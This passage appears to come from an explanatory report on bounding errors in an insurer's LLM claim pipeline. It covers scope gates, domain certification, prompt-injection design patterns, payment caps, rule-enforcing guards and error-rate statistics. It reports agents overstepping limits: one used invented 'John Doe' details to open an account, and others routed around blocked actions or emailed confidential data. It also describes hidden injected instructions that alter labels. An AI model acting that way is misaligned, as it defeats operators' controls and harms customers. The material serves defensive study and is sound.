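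Larson and Leach ran a similar test with real documents. They gave four open-weight models 2,909 pages that belonged to none of the 16 categories and added "none_of_the_above" to the list. Llama 4 Maverick rejected between 3% and 8% of the pages, depending on how the prompt described the categories. Qwen 3 32B rejected between 51% and 64%. More than half of Mistral 7B's rejections were invented labels, such as "legal_document". Larson and Leach counted these labels as correct, but constrained decoding would have blocked them, and the model might then have filed the pages under one of the 16 categories.

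### The cost of turning valid cases away

Larson and Leach did not measure how often the models reject pages they should accept, so a model that rejected everything would score 100% on that test. Rodrigues and Vas measured both kinds of error on 5,500 short messages. Of these, 4,500 belonged to one of 150 request types and 1,000 belonged to none. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the list of types, correctly identified 85.6% of the messages that belonged to none. RoBERTa, trained on 15,250 labelled messages, identified 58.1%.

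Their F1 scores for this task, 85.0% and 73.0%, reveal the other error. If *R* is the share of out-of-scope messages that a model rejects and *P* is the share of its rejections that are right, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\text{and so}\quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

For Haiku, *P* is about 84%, which means it rejected about 1,014 messages, including 158 valid ones, or 3.5% of all valid messages. RoBERTa rejected about 11 valid messages, or 0.2%. Suppose the same rates held for 1,000 letters to the insurer, 20 of which do not belong.

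| Outcome | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope letters rejected | 17 | 12 |
| Out-of-scope letters missed | 3 | 8 |
| Valid letters rejected | 34 | 2 |

With Haiku, two-thirds of the letters sent to an adjuster as out of scope would be ordinary claims. The insurer may accept this extra work if missing an out-of-scope letter could lead to a payment, but may not if someone would notice the mistake anyway.

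Pushing a model to reject more can have a much larger downside than this. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 assistants with narrow roles, such as answering bank customers or scheduling medical appointments, on valid requests and on general-knowledge questions, some of them disguised as part of the job. It also tested seven models with a reminder after each message to forget the text above and focus on their original instructions. The table shows four commercial models, including two of those seven.

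| Model | Valid requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 with reminder | 98.2% | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reminder | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% |

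The reminder made Flash-Lite refuse most of the disguised questions, but also more than four in ten valid requests. The same sentence lowered GPT-5's acceptance rate by less than one point. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at both refusing disguised questions and accepting valid requests, but the insurer would have to measure both after any such change to its prompt.

Lei and colleagues also found that after Llama 3.3 70B, in the role of a personnel assistant, had answered a disguised question, its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. Giving each letter a fresh prompt avoids this problem.

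### A gate with a limit on wrong rejections

The insurer can also check letters before the main model answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, train a simple classifier on the internal activations of an open-weight model, much as Delcourt and colleagues did. The classifier gives each input *x* a score *S*(*x*), and the gate rejects inputs that score above a threshold *τ*. To set the threshold, Li and colleagues score *M* valid examples that the classifier has not seen and choose *τ* so that about a share *ε* of them would be rejected. If future valid inputs resemble these examples statistically, then

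$$\Pr(S(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ is valid}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

With 199 letters and an *ε* of 5%, the gate would wrongly reject at most 5.5% of valid letters on average.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the gate will catch any minimum number of out-of-scope letters. In one comparison, the main version caught every text from a distant task, and 94% of banking requests when the service covered only travel. When the service handled some kinds of banking request and had to reject others, the gate caught only 4% of the requests it should have rejected. That is no better than chance, since it also rejected about 6% of valid text in a control test. Other ways of computing the score raised the 4% to at most 18%. A different experiment on the same banking requests gave much better results, but catching 95% of the out-of-scope requests still meant rejecting 18% of the valid ones.

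Li and colleagues also had a language model reword valid bank requests without changing their meaning. Three of the scoring methods then rejected between 73% and 100% of the reworded versions. If the insurer screened claims with one of these methods, it could reject a valid claim for a burst pipe because the claimant had used a chatbot to polish the letter.

### Domain certification

These detection rates describe only the inputs that testers tried. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted a guarantee for every possible prompt, including those an attacker designs. Their method, VALID, limits what the system can write regardless of the prompt.

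VALID uses two models. The first, *L*, is a capable general model that reads the prompt *x* and writes a reply *y*. The second, the guide model *G*, is much smaller, has learned only from text on the permitted subject, and never sees the prompt. The system works in four steps:

1. *L* writes a reply of *N* tokens.
2. Software computes the probability of that reply under each model, *L*(*y* | *x*) and *G*(*y*).
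3. It releases the reply if log₂[*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] is at most *kN*, where *k* is a limit per token that the operator chooses.
4. Otherwise *L* tries again. After *T* failed attempts, the system abstains.

If *M*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the whole system releases *y*, the certificate is

$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

The bound holds because the system can release *y* only if *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2*ᵏᴺG*(*y*), so each attempt produces and releases *y* with probability at most 2*ᵏᴺG*(*y*). Allowing *T* attempts multiplies this limit by at most *T*. The bound does not contain *x*, so no wording of the prompt can raise it.

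Suppose *k* is 4, *T* is 1 and a reply has 20 tokens. If the reply is off-topic and *G* gives each token an average probability of 1 in 1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, the bound is 2⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶. If the reply is on-topic and *G* gives each token a probability of 1 in 8, the bound is 2²⁰. No probability exceeds one, so the certificate doesn't restrict this reply.

Emde and colleagues call a system *ε*-domain-certified when the bound is at most *ε* for every reply in a forbidden set. They cannot list every forbidden reply, so they check a sample. The bound applies to each reply separately, so a million forbidden replies with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each could together account for one in every thousand replies.

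Meeting the certificate also means rejecting some valid answers. Emde and colleagues built a medical question-answering system from Llama 3 8B and a guide model with 184 million parameters. With *ε* at 10⁻⁵ and a single attempt, it rejected 15% of valid answers. Its score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, with rejected correct answers counted as failures. With *ε* at 10⁻¹⁰, the score was 47.7%.

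A bound on off-topic replies does not limit false replies on the topic. The guide model measures only how much a reply resembles text on the subject. "Your policy covers the floor" and "Your policy does not cover the floor" resemble insurance text about equally, so both could pass although one of them is false. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe VALID as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it. Because the guide model is not given the question, it can also accept a reply that fits a different question. In their example, a tax assistant replies "Once a year", which is a good answer about tax reports but terrible advice about showering.

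The insurer already has a stronger guarantee for its four-field record, because constrained decoding gives every label outside the list a probability of exactly zero. VALID would be more useful for free text, such as a letter explaining a decision to the claimant, because nobody can list every acceptable letter in advance.

### Instructions hidden in the input

A letter about a real burst pipe can also contain a sentence addressed to the model. In prompt injection, the model treats such text as an instruction. Out-of-scope detection offers little protection because the letter belongs to the domain. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, note that a topic classifier judges a message as a whole, so irrelevant text can get through if it accompanies relevant text. Filters that search for injected instructions make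 attacks harder but can't guarantee that they will fail.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They instead propose restricting the system around the model so that untrusted text the model has read cannot trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns, each of which leaves an attacker some influence.

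| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action runs, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | The content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted result | The result for that document |
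| Dual LLM | One model reads outside text but has no tools, and another has tools but never reads the text | The values that the first model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside data | The data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's text before the model writes its reply | The step that the model completed before the removal |

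The insurer's pipeline comes closest to map-reduce if it processes each letter in a separate call. Even if a hostile letter completely controls the model's answer, the claim type is still one of six labels. That label carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, far too few to hold a new instruction, and the next letter starts with a clean prompt. If the model instead wrote a free-text summary for a second model that approves payments, the summary could include the hostile sentence, which could then control the second model too.

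A quotation field and stored reasoning are useful additions to the record, but they reopen this route because the quotation field copies the claimant's own words and the reasoning may repeat them. The insurer can keep both for its adjusters but should not pass them to another model.

Hostile text can still influence which permitted value a model chooses when its output is typed. In examples from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, text in a malicious file can cause the file to be marked as an invoice, and text in a résumé can raise that résumé's score without affecting other candidates. A sentence in a claimant's letter could likewise change "storm" to "water", or a referral to a payment, and the record would pass every check on its form.

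Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could get the same result by sending a real invoice or a particularly good-looking résumé. This is less reassuring for an insurer. If a claimant writes $4,800 instead of $480, an adjuster can compare the false figure with the plumber's bill. But an injected instruction can change the label even when every fact in the letter is true, and an attacker can print it in tiny or white type that the adjuster never notices.

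The paper's ten case studies analyse designs and give no success rates for attacks, so the insurer cannot take an error rate from them. It would have to add hostile letters to its own tests. A good result on those would be weaker evidence than one on ordinary letters, because attackers can keep changing their methods until one works.

Cars have a narrower version of this problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that images designed to fool computer vision remain an open problem after more than a decade of research, so an altered sign could deceive a car's camera. Cars also have to respond to stop signs and traffic lights, but a conventional driving system recognises only a limited set of signs, each with a meaning chosen by its engineers. It would treat a poster reading "ignore the speed limit" as an object beside the road. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the claimant's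 letter as one sequence of tokens, so any sentence in the letter might work as a command.

With a typed record, the insurer is in roughly the same position as the carmaker, because an attacker can cause a misreading but cannot add a new command to the list. A car that misreads a stop sign can still crash, and the harm from a misread letter depends on what the insurer's software does with the record.

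## Limiting the actions a wrong answer can trigger

The insurer's seventh condition was that a wrong answer can do only limited harm. An insurer can claim that its pipeline usually picks the right action, or that even the worst action the pipeline can pick does little harm. The insurer must test the model to support the first claim, but it can support the second without testing by using a fixed list of actions, provided that software outside the model enforces the list and each action on it can do only limited harm.

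The second proviso is easy to overlook. A car can do little except steer, accelerate and brake, and any of these can kill someone.

### The worst payment and the worst day

Suppose the insurer allows three actions: pay up to $200, request documents, or send the letter to an adjuster. The model proposes an action, and the payment software carries it out unless it is a payment above $200. The claimant with the burst pipe has already paid a plumber $480, so that letter should go to an adjuster. If the model misreads the letter or follows an instruction hidden in it, the insurer loses at most $200.

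The payment software has to check the amount itself, because a model can exceed a limit stated in its prompt, and some decoding engines accept a maximum in a schema without enforcing it. A closed list also doesn't ensure that the model uses the listed actions properly. In *SOCpilot* (2026), language models planned responses to computer security incidents using a fixed catalogue of actions. The plans from 800 runs contained no action outside the catalogue, but some broke the rules about which actions need approval. These violations ended once ordinary software checked the plans.

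The $200 limit applies to each payment, but one model reads all 10,000 letters the insurer receives each day. A faulty update could make it approve every letter and cost the insurer $2 million in a day. The software therefore also needs a daily cap on total payments. Correct payments count towards the cap too, because the software can't distinguish them from wrong ones. If a normal day brings 1,000 valid claims averaging $100, any cap below $100,000 would delay some of them.

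Say the insurer chooses $120,000. If *N* is the number of letters a day, *c* the limit per payment, *B* the daily cap and *T* the number of days until someone notices a fault and stops the payments, then

$$\text{wrongful payments} \le T \cdot \min(Nc,\ B)$$

If a fault lasts five days, the insurer loses at most $600,000 with the cap, compared with $10 million without it. The formula doesn't include the model's accuracy, so the bound, unlike an accuracy figure, still holds if the model changes. But *T* depends on people, since an insurer that audits a few payments every day will notice a fault much sooner than one that waits for the quarterly accounts.

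### Free text inside a permitted action

Requesting documents becomes risky when the model writes the request, because the letter could promise to cover a $50,000 loss or include another customer's details. The list still has only three actions, but one of them now takes an argument whose content has no practical limit, and the $200 cap doesn't apply to what the letter promises.

Wu and Gong (2026) tested office assistants in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. In some test cases, the user mentions confidential information in conversation and the assistant includes it in an email to an outsider. Software that tracks which files the assistant has opened misses this leak because the information never came from a file. Wu and Gong's own checker looks for dollar amounts and percentages that match confidential documents, so a paraphrase could easily evade it.

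Short tool arguments can also cause trouble. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes a simulated shop assistant that had to identify a customer reluctant to give any details. The assistant called the permitted lookup tool with an invented name and postcode, "John Doe" and 12345. The tool accepted them and gave the assistant access to an account, and the benchmark scored the task as a success.

The insurer can close most of these gaps by giving the model less to write. A document request can be a fixed letter with a checklist, where the model picks the missing items. The payment software can take the bank account from the policy record, so neither the claimant's letter nor the model's output can change where the money goes.

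### Harmless steps that add up

Five payments of $200 on one claim would each pass the check, but they total $1,000, a sum that should require an adjuster's approval. A claimant who discovers the limit could split one loss across several letters, so the software also needs to keep a running total for each claim and each policyholder.

Spending is easy to limit because amounts can be added up, but limiting the flow of information is harder. In one of Wu and Gong's examples, an assistant reads an overview written for a partner company, then a confidential quarterly report, and emails the partner a summary of both. The assistant is allowed to read either document and to email the partner, but the combination leaks the report. Their checker records every document the assistant has read in the session and treats each outgoing message as if it contained all of them. This catches the leak, but it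 would also block an unrelated email to the partner later in the same session.

General rules about sequences of actions tend to flag harmless runs as well as attacks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged 71.8% of one set of attack chains and 29.3% of harmless runs on another benchmark.

### Payments that never arrive

The loss bound counts only the money that the insurer pays by mistake, so a pipeline that never pays anyone would meet it, even though it would fail a claimant with a flooded kitchen and a valid claim. A self-driving car can usually stop safely when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, but the insurer has no equally neutral action. Asking for documents that the claimant has already sent delays the claim. Sending every letter to an adjuster, at ten minutes each, would create 1,667 hours of work a day,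 and most of the letters would sit in a queue.

The daily cap can cause the same harm. A wave of false claims in the morning could use it up and stop valid payments in the afternoon.

The insurer's list at least doesn't include "reject", so the model can delay a claim but can't refuse it. The software could limit the delay, for example by allowing only one automatic document request per claim and moving any claim still undecided after ten days to the front of the adjusters' queue. This works only if the insurer employs enough adjusters, which no schema can guarantee.

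### Assume-guarantee contracts

The payment limit also depends on other parts of the pipeline. A running total can't reliably enforce the limit if the ledger is a day behind. Engineers can specify these dependencies in assume-guarantee contracts. Each component's contract has an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output when that assumption holds. The components fit together if each component's guarantee satisfies the next component's assumption.

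| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Model with validator | The letter is readable text | The record has a listed action and a numerical amount |
| Payment check | The record has this form and the ledger is current | The payment is within every limit and goes to the policyholder |
| Bank connection | The payment has passed the check | The bank makes exactly one transfer of that sum |

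None of these contracts guarantees that the claimant deserves the money. The insurer could add that guarantee, but only with a probability attached.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three probabilistic contracts for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with tools or machines. Its example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

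- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours or takes a running camera through a bathroom.
- The operational layer compares current conditions with the robot's ODD. It cancels the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer monitors the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

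Bensalem and colleagues argue that one layer can't do all this because the necessary information arrives at different times. One run may find a room open while another with the same plan finds it closed, so a check of the plan alone can't distinguish them. A resident may also step out during only one of two runs in the same corridor. A check that waits for all this information comes too late to stop an unauthorised plan from starting.

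This is a good argument for checking at three different times, but a weaker one for building three separate components. A single program could run all three checks, and Bensalem and colleagues count such a program as three layers with hidden boundaries, so the need for three layers is partly a matter of definition. They have a better, practical reason for making the boundaries visible, which is that an assessor can then test each layer separately. The insurer's pipeline has rough counterparts to all three layers. It can check the proposed action against the rules, then against the current ledger, and finally check whether the transfer went through exactly once.

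### Combining the layers' probabilities

Let *p<sub>U</sub>*, *p<sub>O</sub>* and *p<sub>F</sub>* be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the three failure probabilities, so

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge \max(0,\ p_U + p_O + p_F - 2)$$

This holds however the failures depend on each other. An assessor who also knows how well each layer works when the earlier ones have succeeded can calculate the exact value:

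$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O \mid U} \cdot p_{F \mid OU}$$

Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a lower bound of 0.77. If the user layer removes plans that would cause trouble later, the second and third probabilities might rise to 0.94 and 0.96 for the remaining plans. The product is then 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857.

All three guarantees have to hold, so the system can't be safer than its weakest layer. If *p<sub>O</sub>* falls to 0.75, the lower bound drops to 0.62. Improving the other two layers to 0.99 still raises the bound only to 0.73.

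These numbers illustrate the formulas and aren't targets for a real system, since a robot that was unsafe on one visit in seven would be unacceptable. Real values would have to come from tests. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method can properly estimate all of them for language model agents, because each step depends on earlier ones and several layers may use the same model and fail together. A payment limit in ordinary code avoids these difficulties because its correctness doesn't depend on the model.

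Bensalem and colleagues doubt that training safe behaviour into the model, as some researchers prefer, can replace contracts where certification is necessary, though they consider it a useful complement. Like some other researchers, they prefer yes-or-no guarantees to probabilities where such guarantees are achievable, but they think these are out of reach for a whole system with an unpredictable model and imperfect sensors. The insurer's pipeline needs a yes-or-no guarantee for the size of a payment and a probability that the payment is right.

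They also accept that three successive checks may be too slow for fast control loops, so they limit their proposal to agents that plan over longer periods. Their answer on usefulness is the least satisfying, because a layer that blocked every action could meet its contract and they have no theory of how to balance safety against completing the task. They cite one system that stopped nearly all attacks without losing much task success, which is encouraging but doesn't protect the insurer against withheld payments.

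### Simple guards and what they have to see

The case for relying on simple checks predates language model agents. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the limits of testing. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Showing by tests alone that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years. Aircraft makers instead rely mainly on understanding the design, but nobody understands the internal workings of a learned model well enough to do the same.

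Bloomfield and Rushby want to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. A drone flown by a neural network can have a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. An ordinary navigation system tracks the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary even if the network flies badly.

They raise the main objection themselves, which is that a guard also has to perceive the world. A car's guard can apply a perfect rule about keeping away from pedestrians, but it usually needs machine learning to find them. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software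 would have had the same problem.

A guard can avoid classification by braking for any obstacle, but it will then brake hard for cardboard boxes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, among other things, dividing the ODD into much narrower micro-ODDs, each with its own simple guard. In dense traffic, the guard could use radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it could use cameras to look further ahead and slow the car earlier. Each guard has less to perceive, which should make it easier to verify. But the system still has to recognise which micro-ODD the car is in, and Bloomfield and Rushby say only that doing this without AI is conceivable.

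The insurer's payment limits resemble the geofence, because the guard reads only numbers from the insurer's own systems. A rule against automatic payment when someone has been injured is more like the pedestrian rule, because applying it requires reading the letter. The insurer could use a separate classifier just to detect injuries, which is a narrow task and fairly easy to test. But the classifier will make some errors, so the rule is no longer a hard limit.

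Wu and Gong measured how much a guard's accuracy depends on the information available to it. They gave five models 120 office tasks. In half of them, doing what the user asked would break a company rule. In one such task, the user asks the assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but one of the files is only for managers and the personnel department, and nothing visible to the assistant shows this. A guard that searched the visible text for sensitive words and figures judged 68.8% of the runs correctly, compared with 93.0% for a guard with access to the company's records about each file and recipient.

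The first guard was deliberately simple, and the second had complete records, which a real company may lack. Even with those records, the second guard failed to block 37 of the 304 violations, mostly because its rules did not cover the situation.

### How well rule enforcement works

Several studies have tested guards on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent's prompt contains the company's policy, but many of the tools in the airline tasks carry out any well-formed request, including those the policy forbids.

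*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model once, to translate the written policy into rules. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against these rules. It relies on tool results and the customer's messages, and ignores the agent's claims about either. The table shows results for an agent based on Gemma 4 26B, with violations counted by a separate, hand-written set of rules.

| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
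|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted changes that reached the tools | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share of these that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline figure without the gate assumes a strict reading of the policy, in which a customer must confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the figure is 36.8%. The agent with the gate made far fewer changes to airline bookings but completed at least as many tasks, so the gate did not reduce violations simply by stopping all work. The differences in task completion in the table are too small to be statistically significant. Nearly all the remaining violations involved parts of the policy that the translated rules did not cover.

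Translated rules can also be wrong. One policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the language model turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying conversations that the agent had handled successfully. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. Another rule blocked every tool, including the ones that perform authentication, until the customer had been authenticated. Yu and colleagues' software detects this kind of deadlock automatically.

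In a separate banking test with injected instructions, the gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent diverted a payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the rules allowed.

Hand-written rules need testing too. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four checks to an airline agent based on GPT-4o-mini and raised its task success from 29.6% to 42.0%. A larger repeat produced almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that test. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. They had to examine each check separately to find this, because overall success had still improved.

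Reddy and colleagues also let an action through whenever a check crashed. That avoids false refusals in an experiment, but the insurer's loss bound would no longer hold, so a payment check that crashes has to stop the payment. Their method works only for rules that software can decide from recorded data. It guarantees that forbidden actions are blocked, but the agent may still fail to find a permitted one. On one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

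The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same gap in other systems. It describes agents that found another unsafe route after a guard blocked the direct one, and concludes that no current system can reliably complete tasks safely at scale after an action is blocked. Formally verified guards can also lower task success. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which verifies its guardrails with the proof checker Lean, raised task success by about 2.5 percentage points on airline and telecom tasks but lowered it by 7.9 points on retail tasks.

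An operator could use another language model as the guard, which can at least read free text. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), three such guards let through between 10% and 17% of the violations, and another trained for the job let through about 8%. Such a guard can reduce the number of wrong payments, but only the limits in the payment software cap their total.

### Who can rely on the limit

The insurer can now state that its pipeline pays at most $200 on a letter and $120,000 a day without human approval. This claim holds for any letter, including one about cargo ships or one with hidden instructions, so the insurer doesn't have to specify which letters it covers. The claim is useful to those who would bear the loss, such as the insurer's owners, and to its auditors.

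It is much less useful to a claimant. The list of actions and the ten-day clock guarantee that no model will reject the claim and that a person will eventually see it if it stalls. Whether the claimant gets the right amount still depends on how well the model reads the letter.

The insurer doesn't have to grant all three actions at once. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed agents that help run computer networks and IT services. They propose a contract for each level of authority that lists the permitted tools, the required evidence, the independent checks, the budget, and how to undo changes. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change anything.

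Following this approach, the insurer could let the model only request documents at first, then allow payments of up to $50, and later $200, with an audit before each increase. This works well for small payments because the insurer can afford to lose some of them. To let the pipeline settle burst-pipe claims worth several thousand dollars, the insurer has to raise both the limit per payment and the daily cap. The worst-case loss soon exceeds what it can afford, and it then has to know how often the model is wrong.

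## Error rates and abstention for a closed set of answers

The insurer's eighth condition was that it knows the error rate. A closed list of labels makes the rate much easier to measure, because software can compare the model's label with an adjuster's and count the differences. A letter explaining a decision to a claimant is harder to grade. If nine of its sentences are right and one is misleading, adjusters may disagree about whether to count an error.

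*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that the usual measures of a model's reliability need a yes-or-no verdict on each output, and that nobody has settled how to reach one when many different answers are valid. Even short free answers can be hard to judge. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) used software to mark models' answers to questions about financial documents, and an audit of that software showed that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how it marked the answers.

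### The binomial bound

Suppose adjusters check the claim type on 3,000 randomly chosen letters and find no errors. The true error rate *p* could still be above zero. If errors on different letters are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* letters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{and so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

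For 3,000 letters, *p* is 0.0998%. If the true error rate were higher, a test with no errors would happen less than 5% of the time. The test therefore supports an error rate below about 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 errors in a million records. At 10,000 letters a day, the insurer produces a million records in 100 days.

If the adjusters find *k* errors, the limit is the value of *p* that solves

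$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit. For 3,000 letters it gives:

| Errors found | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Errors this allows in a million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 5,600 |

As a rule of thumb, supporting an error rate of *p* takes about 3/*p* letters without a single error. For a rate of one in 1,000, that is 3,000 letters, or 500 hours of an adjuster's time at ten minutes a letter. A rate of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 letters and 50,000 hours, so the insurer can't realistically prove that its errors are that rare.

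The adjusters' own labels also have to be wrong less often than the error rate they are used to test. The insurer can't reach 12,000 cases by counting each record's four fields separately, because errors within a record are rarely independent.

### Rare classes and subgroups

The 0.1% limit applies to all letters together. If theft claims make up 1% of the post, the test contains about 30 of them, and getting all 30 right supports only an error rate below 9.5% for theft claims. Rarer kinds of letter may not appear in the test at all. A model could mislabel every letter of a kind that makes up 0.09% of the post and still meet the limit, if it made no other errors.

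To get the same 0.1% limit for theft alone, the adjusters would need 3,000 theft letters, which is about a month's supply. They can't find these letters by searching for the model's "theft" labels, because that search would miss every theft letter the model had labelled as something else.

### Answering only above a threshold

If the error rate is too high, the insurer can let the model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and send the other letters to an adjuster. This is selective classification. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the theory to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener, and its use with deep neural networks to Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017. The share of cases the model answers is its coverage, and a higher threshold usually trades coverage for accuracy. A test on 1,000 letters might look like this:

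| Confidence threshold | Letters answered | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 17 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Even with the strictest threshold, this insurer could not yet claim an error rate below 1%, because the 600 remaining letters are too few to support that claim.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the fewest cases a model must withhold to reach a target. Let *μ* be the error rate when the model answers everything, *α* the target and *A* the share withheld. At best, every withheld answer is a wrong one, so

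$$\frac{\mu - A}{1 - A} \le \alpha \quad\text{and so}\quad A \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The insurer has to withhold at least 41 letters in 1,000 to cut the error rate from 5% to 1%. It will usually have to withhold many more, because no real confidence score ranks all the wrong answers lowest.

Choosing the threshold that looks best on the test letters also makes the result too optimistic. Kotte avoids this by starting with the strictest threshold, computing an upper limit on the error rate at each step down, and stopping at the first threshold whose limit exceeds the target. If the calibration cases are drawn at random from the same population as later cases, the selected threshold has at most a 10% chance of missing that target.

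Kotte tried this on 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target, using open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. With targets of 20% or lower, between 51 and 80 combinations passed, depending on the formula for the limit, and none of these exceeded its target on the test data. On an easy JSON extraction task, where the error rate was about 3%, the method passed without withholding any answers. At a target of 10%, almost no combinations passed on the harder tasks, which included question answering and finding names in text. Newer models make fewer errors and should pass more often, but the method works best on tasks the model already does well.

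### How far to trust a model's confidence

A threshold needs a confidence score, which has two common sources. Software can read the probability the model assigns to the label's token, or it can prompt the model to output its confidence as a number.

Calibration and ranking are separate measures of how good either score is. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It ranks well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

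Selective classification depends mainly on how well a model's confidence ranks its answers, and that ranking can be useful even when calibration is very poor. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10%. The estimates still had an AUROC of 0.71, and the model resolved three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80–89%, compared with two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found a similar pattern in football forecasts, where accuracy rose from 49.8% in the lowest confidence group to 73.1% in the highest.

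Developers rarely publish figures on either property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outside tests show large differences between models. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it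 doesn't measure calibration alone.

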